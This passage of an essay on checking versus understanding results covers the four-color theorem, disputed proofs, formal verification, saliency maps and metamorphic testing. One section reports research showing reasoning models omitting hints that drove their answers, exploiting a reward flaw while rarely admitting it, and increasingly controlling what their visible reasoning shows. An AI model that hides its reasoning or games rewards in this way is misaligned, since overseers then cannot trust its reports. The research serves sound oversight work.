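Swapping blue and green from B doesn't help, because the chain runs through P and S to D, and D would turn blue. Swapping blue and yellow from B fails for the same reason, because that chain runs through Q and S to E. The first chain stops the red-yellow chain from C reaching E, and the second stops the red-green chain from A reaching D. Kempe would therefore turn A green and C yellow, which leaves red free for M.

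But the first swap also turns P red, the second turns Q red, and P touches Q. Doing the swaps one at a time doesn't help either, because once A and P have changed, the red-yellow chain from C runs through Q and P to E, so the second swap turns E red.

The last column shows that the map needs only four colors. Heawood's map also needed only four, so he had refuted Kempe's argument but not the theorem. He also used Kempe's idea to prove that five colors are always enough, since the proof for five colors needs only a single swap. Appel and Haken's program used the same swaps in 1976.

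Kempe's readers had a partial explanation that worked for regions with four neighbors, and they trusted it for regions with five. The test of understanding given earlier, carrying an idea to new cases, would have exposed the mistake if somebody had tried his argument on an awkward enough map.

### Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture

Heawood could show everyone a map, but a dispute is harder to settle when few people can follow the argument. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which is about sums *a* + *b* = *c* whose terms have no common factor. The conjecture relates *c* to the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, each used only once. For 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343, which is 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, the product is 2 × 3 × 109 × 23 = 15,042, and *c* is about the product raised to the power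 1.63. The conjecture is that, for any fixed power above 1, *c* exceeds that power of the product for only finitely many sums.

After visiting Mochizuki for a week in March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued in *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture* that his proof fails at a step called Corollary 3.12, and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki's theory compares sizes measured in several copies of the same number system. Roughly, Scholze and Stix claimed that once the copies are matched to each other consistently, the inequality he needs becomes empty. In their view, the mistake resembles calculating a profit from changing dollars to euros to yen and back, using exchange rates that don't agree with each other.

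Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his theory has to keep apart, and so had refuted only their own simplified version of it. Neither side persuaded the other. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor, but Fukui notes that a special committee without him decided to publish them. Most number theorists still do not accept the proof. Gerd Faltings, who had supervised Mochizuki's doctorate, tried to read some of the papers and gave up, according to a seminar page from Wellesley College. He said that a mathematician with a good idea also has to be able to explain it.

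Nobody has written Mochizuki's argument out in a proof assistant. If somebody did and the kernel accepted it, the objection would fail, whatever people thought of the explanation. If the attempt broke down at Corollary 3.12, it would show exactly what Mochizuki still has to prove, though it would not prove the step wrong.

Fukui, a psychiatrist, describes writing about 60 pages to argue that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee found no mistake but doubted the argument, and suggested formalizing it in Lean. One step relied on certain polynomials not being squares of polynomials. That isn't enough, because such a polynomial can still have a square number as a value. For example, *t*² + 1 equals 1 when *t* is 0. To formalize the step, Fukui had to state separately what it required, and he then saw that he had never proved it.

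An author's good reputation can keep other people from checking the work. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was false. He concluded that nobody checks the difficult technical arguments of an author they trust. Fukui recounts that Voevodsky spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

### Masullo's draft

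Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis also came with an expert's recommendation. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the proof was "so far looking good" and that he had great faith in the judgment of Brian Conrad, the Stanford number theorist who had been reading it. Vakil said he was posting it early and asked people to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

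Readers could see some of the gaps without knowing any number theory. The final result depends on a formula that relates the primes to the zeros of the functions in question. Alain Connes had proved a version for finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo set out to extend it to all of them. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that the section meant to join the pieces, on page 514, consists of a footnote reading "Include section." The chapter that should derive the hypothesis is two pages long and omits its main theorem, which the next chapter cites. The draft also has 17 broken cross-references.

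A reader on the website LessWrong, who went through the draft with AI tools, thought that the formulas for individual primes might be a real contribution. But the missing step to all primes is almost as hard as the hypothesis itself. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) reports that Masullo and Conrad already knew of omissions and had wanted another year to deal with them. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that by November 25 Masullo was describing the manuscript as far from ready. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reports that Vakil would accept it only if every doubt were resolved to the mathematical community's satisfaction.

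Much of what Masullo wanted to prove is now known to be true, because Alpöge's Lean proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, though Masullo's claim extends to a somewhat wider class. The Lean proof doesn't support his argument, since a wrong method can still give a correct answer. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4.

Alpöge's own four-page note shows that a sketch of a correct proof can also put readers off. His informal description made no sense to experts, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A reader judging the two documents by how they sounded would probably have preferred Masullo's.

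### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians trusted the classification of finite simple groups long before anyone checked it, and their trust turned out to be justified. The theorem sorts the building blocks of all finite groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof is about 15,000 pages long and has roughly a hundred authors.

Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, remained unfinished until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published more than 1,200 pages on it in 2004. People used the theorem throughout those 21 years. The missing case turned out to contain no new groups, so using the theorem caused no errors and could not have revealed the gap.

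On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, wrote the proof in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Even with the machine check, people still have to confirm some of the definitions.

Minor errors are unsurprising, given how mathematicians write. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs as full of gaps and tacit assumptions, and often containing small mistakes. An expert who understands why a theorem holds can usually repair such mistakes. Kempe's mistake was different because his whole proof depended on the faulty step, and no local repair could fix it.

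The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart before somebody checks. Scott Kominers had taught a famous 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann dozens of times when Axiom Math's software flagged an unproved assumption in it. He asked his colleagues, who replied that the assumption made sense and that Aumann must have known it, according to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). They may well have been right, but their confidence in Aumann did not prove the assumption.

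The classification shows that a long, unchecked proof can be sound. But Axiom Math chose a proof that specialists had studied and partly rewritten over several decades, so the example doesn't show how often such proofs are sound.

### Heat maps and random networks

An explanation of an AI model's image classification is usually meant to show why the model gave its answer, so it can be false even if the answer is right. A popular kind of explanation is a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most. People tend to be reassured when a model labels an image "bird" and the map highlights a bird.

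Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. Because this destroys what the network learned about birds, a map that shows how the trained network reached its answer should change a great deal.

Some methods passed, including the simplest, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its maps were different after the weights were randomized. But maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again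 produced maps much like those for properly trained networks.

This can happen in a very simple model. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, and the heat map displays each pixel's product. In a picture of a white 7 on a black background, the black pixels have brightness 0, so their products are 0 whatever the weights are. The map will be shaped like a 7 even if the weights are random.

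Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map could still misrepresent how the network uses the image. A more direct check is to change the highlighted part of the image and see whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays.

### What reasoning models leave out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning looks like an explanation of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the explanation is complete. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, because nothing else in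 the question had changed. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so a reader could not take length as a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

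The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR (2025) tried hints that took several steps of work to decode, and the models almost always showed that work. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a step the model needs to write out than about one it can do without writing.

That distinction may protect readers less as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not recommend ignoring the reasoning, since no other method can yet fully replace it. But a reader can't treat the absence of a suspicious step in the visible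 reasoning as evidence that the model didn't take one.

### Why wrong explanations persuade people

People are poor judges of their own understanding, which makes a bad explanation harder to notice. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks (*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, 2002). The volunteers rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked.

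Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films. One likely reason is that people can easily tell whether they remember a capital, but may mistake recognizing the parts of a lock for knowing how they work together. Someone who feels sure they understand a program's answer can apply the same test by trying to write out the explanation without looking at it.

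Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more persuasive. Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with added remarks about the brain that explained nothing (*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 2008). The remarks made the bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary readers and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

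The danger with AI advice is that an explanation may persuade people equally well whether the advice is right or wrong. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice, including when it was wrong. Participants who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only how confident the AI was.

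A transparent model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw exactly how the model combined features such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its prediction. Participants who saw how a two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output. But participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

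Other experiments found that explanations can help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. They had little reason to check an explanation when doing so took as much effort as solving the maze.

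## Checks that also explain

In the maze experiment, explanations helped when they made the AI's answer easier for people to check. An explanation is itself a complete check when the facts a checker confirms are also the facts that make the result true, and there are few enough of them for a person to follow.

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that 8,051 is not prime, but it doesn't show where the factors came from. The equation 8,051 = 90² − 7² is a better certificate. It is just as easy to check, and because *a*² − *b*² equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), it also shows why 83 and 97 are factors. A reader who understands this can use it on other numbers. For example, 9,991 is 100² − 3², so it equals 97 × 103.

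### Certificates that give the reason

Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarreled with. A program reports that this is impossible and prints a loop of five names: Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve. Each has quarreled with the next, and Eve has quarreled with Ann. The host can check this certificate by looking up the five quarrels. She can see the reason by trying to seat the five guests. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben has to sit at the second, Cal at the first, Dee at the second and Eve at the first, but Eve has quarreled with Ann, who is already there. Guests in a loop have to alternate between the tables, which works only if their number is even.

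The host now knows that bigger tables won't help, and that this obstacle disappears if Cal and Dee make up, though the guest list may contain another odd loop. If there are no odd loops, she can always find a seating by placing one guest and alternating outward from there. A program can therefore always return either a seating or an odd loop.

She can also apply the idea to a new case with a third table and a sixth guest, Fay, who has quarreled with all five of the others. Wherever Fay sits, the others have only two tables left, and the host already knows that two are not enough. Some impossible plans for three tables have no such simple reason, and a program may have to use a long resolution proof instead, which doesn't explain why the plan is impossible.

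Linear programming provides certificates that explain by how much a result would change. Suppose a bakery earns $3 on each tray of bread and $5 on each tray of cake. Every tray needs an hour in the oven, which is free for 4 hours. A tray of bread takes 1 pound of butter and a tray of cake takes 3, and the bakery has 6 pounds. If it bakes *x* trays of bread and *y* of cake, it wants to make 3*x* + 5*y* as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

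*x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6.

A program answers that the bakery should make three trays of bread and one of cake, which earns $14. Its certificate consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. Twice the oven limit plus the butter limit gives

2(*x* + *y*) + (*x* + 3*y*) = 3*x* + 5*y* ≤ 2 × 4 + 6 = 14.

This proves that no plan can earn more than $14. The multipliers are also prices. An extra hour of oven time is worth $2 to the bakery, and an extra pound of butter is worth $1. With five hours of oven time, for instance, the best plan is four and a half trays of bread and half a tray of cake, which earns $16. The baker can also use the prices to judge a new product. A tray of pastries that needs an hour in the oven and 2 pounds of butter would use $4 worth of oven time and butter, so it is worth baking only if it earns more than $4.

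These prices hold only within a certain range. Once the oven is free for six hours, the best plan is six trays of bread and only butter limits the bakery, so a seventh hour is worth nothing. With seven hours, the multipliers 2 and 1 would still give a correct upper limit of $20, but the bakery could earn only $18.

An airline's schedule might have 100,000 limits instead of two. A computer can check the multipliers in the same way, and a manager can still read off what one more aircraft would be worth. But nobody could understand all 100,000 at once, so a person can use the certificate to understand parts of the answer, but not the whole reason for it.

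### Two proofs of one formula

Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, uses the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 to distinguish checking from understanding. Adding the numbers one by one verifies that the total is 5,050. Writing them in a row, with the same numbers backward underneath, shows why. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together come to 10,100, and one row is half of that. The same argument proves that 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*.

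Proof by induction establishes the same formula differently. The formula is right for *n* = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is right for some *n*, then adding the next number gives

*n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2,

which is what the formula predicts for *n* + 1. So it is right for 2, therefore for 3, and so on. Both proofs are valid and short, and a proof assistant would accept either. Many readers feel that only the pairing proof explains the formula, and philosophers have tried to say what the difference consists of.

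Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterizes something in the theorem, so that changing the property changes the theorem in a way one can follow. The pairing works because the numbers go up by equal steps. The steps in 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 39 are also equal, so each of the ten columns adds up to 42 and the sum is half of 420, or 210. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 go up by unequal steps, so the columns add up to different totals, 17 and 13, and the method fails. Steiner objected that the induction relies on a property of the set of all natural numbers, which the theorem does not mention.

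Induction can also prove the formulas for these other sums, including *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6 for the squares, but somebody has to supply each formula first. The pairing proof produces the formula as well as confirming it. This seems to be much of why people like it, and it fits Steiner's account fairly well.

Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain the theorems they prove. An induction need not begin at 1. We could instead confirm the formula for 5, where both sides are 15, and then prove that it carries over from each number to the next one up and the next one down. Lange reasoned that if the usual proof explains the theorem, then the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5, and if the proof that starts from 5 explains it, then the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. Two facts can't explain each other, so the proofs can't both be explanatory. Since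 Lange saw no reason to prefer one to the other, he concluded that neither is. Aristotle could choose between a similar pair of arguments about the planets by saying that nearness causes the lack of twinkling and not the reverse, but the cases of a formula for a sum don't cause one another.

Alan Baker objected in 2010 that Lange's two proofs are not equally good. The usual one starts at 1 and needs one rule, while the other starts at an arbitrary number and needs two. This objection is enough to block Lange's argument, because explanations might run only from 1 upward, but it doesn't show that induction explains. Still, the induction shows that *n*(*n* + 1)/2 grows by the same amount as the sum each time a term is added, and a reader who notices this has learned more than that the formula is true.

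Lange's own account, from later work, is that we ask for an explanation when a result has a striking feature, and that a proof explains the result if it derives that feature from a similar one in the problem. If nothing about a result is striking, it makes no sense on this view to ask for more than a proof. The claim about the digits 1 to 9 fits this account well. People are struck that all 362,880 numbers behave alike, and the explanation is that they all have the same digit sum. A drawback is that what strikes one person may not strike another, so whether a proof explains a result would depend partly on who is reading it.

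Steiner's account is easier to use when assessing a proof, because the assessor can change something in the theorem and see whether the proof shows the effect of that change.

### Where the curve seeds came from

Sometimes the thing that needs explaining is a single number. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their form as

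*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means keeping only remainders on division by a large prime *p*. The security of such a curve depends on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. For nearly all values of *b*, it should be secure as far as anyone knows, but somebody might be able to engineer a weak one.

To prevent this, the standard derived *b* by hashing a seed, so nobody could choose *b* first and work backward to a seed. Anyone could confirm that each published seed produced the published curve. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and it could in principle have tried a vast number of them until one gave a curve it knew how to break. As Cook points out, the agency did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

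The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He had forgotten the exact words, so nobody could test the story, and people spent years guessing phrases.

In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic found the real source of the seeds with Claude's help. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirms it with his own program. Whoever generated the seeds had started an ordinary random number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock. Their program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried each group as a seed, and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. Valsorda started the generator from August 16, 1997, at 01:52:34 UTC, and the 1,842nd group was the seed of P-256, which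 Anthropic gives as its example.

Rerunning the generator is a very strong check. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so allowing any starting second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 7,026 groups, the most that any of the main curves needed, gives only about 440 billion candidates. A 160-bit seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. If the output were unrelated to the published seed, the chance that any candidate would match it would be less than one in 10³⁶. The researchers must have tried other procedures before this one, but even after a trillion failed searches of this size, the chance of a coincidental match would be less than one in 10²⁴.

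The same rerun explains why P-256 has its particular seed. Someone ran the program at that second, and a second later the seed would have been different. This also limits what the NSA could have done. Valsorda supposes that it could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, which gives about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to use 70 bits of freedom to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. If reaching one takes about 2⁷⁰ attempts, a billion attempts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

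It is still unclear why the program skipped roughly half of the seeds that appear to meet every requirement, including one for P-256 and three for a smaller curve, P-224. Valsorda suspects a bug, or a validity test that used up some of the generator's output, but neither explanation fits well. The skipped seeds matter little for security because he had already allowed for 16 choices at each starting time.

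Cook says that Anthropic showed the curves had no backdoor. Valsorda's claim is narrower and better supported. The explanation rules out a backdoor that needed a rare curve, but if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, a billion choices would have been more than enough to find a weak curve. Such a common weakness is implausible because cryptographers have looked for one for more than 25 years.

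### Shorter proofs about neural networks

A neural network's accuracy can also be proved, and here explanations measurably affect the proof's length. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were one-layer transformers, a very simple version of the design behind language models, and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

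Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks did it. A transformer gives each item in its input a share of its attention. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copied whatever they attended to. Given 10, 12, 9 and 3, a network would put about 90% of its attention on the 12.

The simplest way to prove accuracy is to run the network on every possible input, which requires none of this. There are 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, which a computer can manage. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion.

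Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, using different amounts of what they knew about the mechanism. One relies on the attention step working like a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler lists of four numbers, with at most three different values, it must also be right on the more varied lists of four that mix them, so the proof needs to test only the simpler lists. For still shorter proofs, they treated attention as depending only on a number's size and assumed that everything this description leaves out does as much harm as possible.

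| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Test only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for combining terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The technique missing from the last row stops a proof from being needlessly pessimistic. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to a score and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that bounds the parts separately adds their worst cases, 0 and −10, and so shows only that the total is at least −10, as if *y* could be 0 in one place and 10 in another. Someone who knows both parts depend on *y* can combine them before looking for the worst case.

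So understanding made the proofs far shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that matched the simple description of attention more closely. The guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation. A false explanation can't get a good grade just by looking plausible, as a heat map can, because the method's general argument holds for any network. A wrong description can make the guaranteed accuracy too low but never too high.

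The main obstacle is small errors that add up. If a description leaves out 100 effects, each of which could push a score up or down by 1, their total will typically be around 10 if they are unrelated. Without information about how they are related, a proof has to allow for 100. In one case, Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, and the worst-case error grew so large that the guarantee became useless, although the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel out.

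The networks were also far simpler than any in practical use, and Gross and colleagues learned nothing fundamentally new about them from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* recommends the approach as a general way to judge explanations of networks. In one of two follow-up papers it lists, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and did so about three times as fast as testing every input. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee, which suggests that the method can distinguish more complete explanations from less complete ones.

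### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

People who look for an explanation of a verified result usually assume there is one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated this assumption as the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the reason. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons (2024)* distinguishes the no-coincidence principle from Gowers's no-miracles principle, which concerns facts that are unexpected for reasons other than probability.

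The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI safe, wants to know whether such reasons always exist for neural networks. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. The conjecture concerns circuits that map 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits and are reversible, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. Such a circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

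With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

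ARC conjectures that there is a fast program, the verifier, that reads a circuit together with a short piece of advice and then accepts or rejects. Two things must be true of it:

- For every circuit with the property, some piece of advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice is meant to show the structure that makes the property unsurprising. It is weaker than a certificate, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the conjecture's 99% were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that negative answers such as "no seating exists" have short certificates. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP.

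The conjecture remains open. ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This result would make a proof more valuable, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true. ARC's own evidence is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle, and ARC acknowledges that some researchers don't share this intuition.

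Even a proof would not guarantee understanding. ARC does not expect people to be able to read the advice for a large network, which may be as long and as hard to understand as the network itself. Under the definition used here, an explanation must be something a person can understand, so such advice would not be an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on a more practical goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. The center wants to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability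 separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them.

ARC also gives an example of a track record that doesn't explain the result. In it, a circuit outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone has tried. A tester who chose those inputs at random would conclude that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count only those hundred 1s until it found a structural reason to expect more. The tester has good evidence that such a reason exists but doesn't know what it is.

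### What mathematicians want from a proof

The large number of machine-checked theorems in 2026 has revived an argument about whether a proof serves its purpose if nobody understands it. Most of those who answer no draw on William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston held that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are valuable largely because of what their proofs help other people understand.

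According to Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, a proof that gives this kind of insight shows the reader which steps are difficult, which are new and which are routine. A reader who knows this can guess how far the argument will generalize and where a mistake would be most serious. Understanding a proof therefore helps with checking it, at least when people do the checking.

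In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding anything, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can use. The two used to go together, because no mathematician could write a very complicated proof without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce the logical kind alone. De Toffoli and Duede think a problem is not solved until it has a proof of both kinds, and they classify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an answer rather than a solution. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has called the missing part a "motivated explanation".

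DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, deny that an unreadable formal proof is a proof. In their view, it conveys only one bit, "verified" or "not verified". They think hundreds of AI manuscripts will exhaust the attention needed for the social process they described in 1979.

One of DeMillo and Lipton's examples shows that readers can find things a check would miss. Leonhard Euler's formula says that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula applies to. Tests on ordinary solids alone would not have turned up these exceptions, but someone who understands the formula can see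 that the hollow cube gives 4 because it has two separate surfaces and each contributes 2.

Still, DeMillo and Lipton undervalue the single bit that a checker's verdict provides. A mathematician who knows that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples. A formal proof also holds more information than its verdict. Anyone can delete one of a theorem's assumptions and run the checker again. If the checker still accepts the proof, the theorem doesn't need that assumption. If it rejects the proof, the theorem may need the assumption, or only this particular proof may. This is a crude way to find out what the result depends on, but it works even on a proof that nobody has read.

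Years of expert refereeing had not settled whether Thomas Hales's sphere-packing proof was correct, which is a good reason to put reliability first. Thurston's own work is another reason. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that he had announced a great theorem about three-dimensional spaces without a complete proof, and that such an announcement could become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Others could not safely build on the theorem and would get little credit for filling in the details. Thurston wrote his 1994 essay partly in reply.

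If a result is already certain, its explanation can perhaps come later. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover the ideas about modularity that made the real proof important. Recent experience is encouraging, since people had shorter, more readable versions of the Riemann hypothesis proof within days.

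But they may not always want to do this work. In his essay, Thurston recalled that early in his career he had proved a string of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because they thought he was answering all its questions, although many interesting ones remained. He concluded that he had given them results when they wanted understanding. DeMillo and Lipton report that Terence Tao worries similarly that undigested solutions from AI will discourage people from looking for more insightful ones.

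Park proposes paying for explanations through "comprehension residencies," in which mathematicians would study important machine-made proofs, simplify them and extract their ideas. This would help with the incentive problem, because residents would not need to prove anything new. But a short explanation may not exist for every proof. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, people are still looking for one that explains why four colors are enough.

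## Results with neither a check nor an explanation

Anyone can at least rerun the proof of the four-color theorem, but people can neither check nor explain some other results. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, calls the programs that produce such results non-testable, meaning that nobody has a practical way to tell whether their output is right. Such programs are common in science and engineering, because people often write a program when they have no other way to find the answer.

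### Partial checks

Testers can still look for mistakes by running the program on simpler cases with known answers. An engineer whose program calculates the stresses in a bridge can try it on a single beam, for which textbooks give a formula. A wrong answer shows that the program is faulty, but a right answer is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because some mistakes affect only complicated structures.

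*Metamorphic testing* compares a program's outputs with one another. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* with several examples, including a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If the program gives a distance of 34 from one town to another, it should also give 34 for the journey back, provided there are no one-way roads. For any town along the route, the shortest distance from the start to that town and the shortest distance from there to the end should add up to 34. A mismatch proves the program is wrong, even if the tester never finds out the right distance. But a program that overstated every distance by 10% would pass both tests.

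Chen and his colleagues aim their tests at common programming mistakes. Suppose a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by starting in the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the number. A bug makes it discard one number too many whenever it moves right. It still finds 25 in the correct place. A tester who then looks up the neighbors of 25 will discover the bug, because the program reports that 18 and 40 are missing.

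A routine for calculating sines illustrates the limits of such tests. The sine of an angle *x* equals the sine of 180° − *x* (π − *x* in radians), so a tester can check whether the two outputs match without knowing the correct value. The table gives the results for a correct routine and two wrong ones. The first wrong routine uses an approximation from seventh-century India, 4*x*(180 − *x*)/(40,500 − *x*(180 − *x*)). The second returns the sine of 25 times the angle.

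| Angle | Correct sine | Old approximation | Sine of 25 times the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 45° | 0.7071 | 0.7059 | 0.7071 |
| 90° | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 10° | 0.1736 | 0.1753 | −0.9397 |
| 170° | 0.1736 | 0.1753 | −0.9397 |

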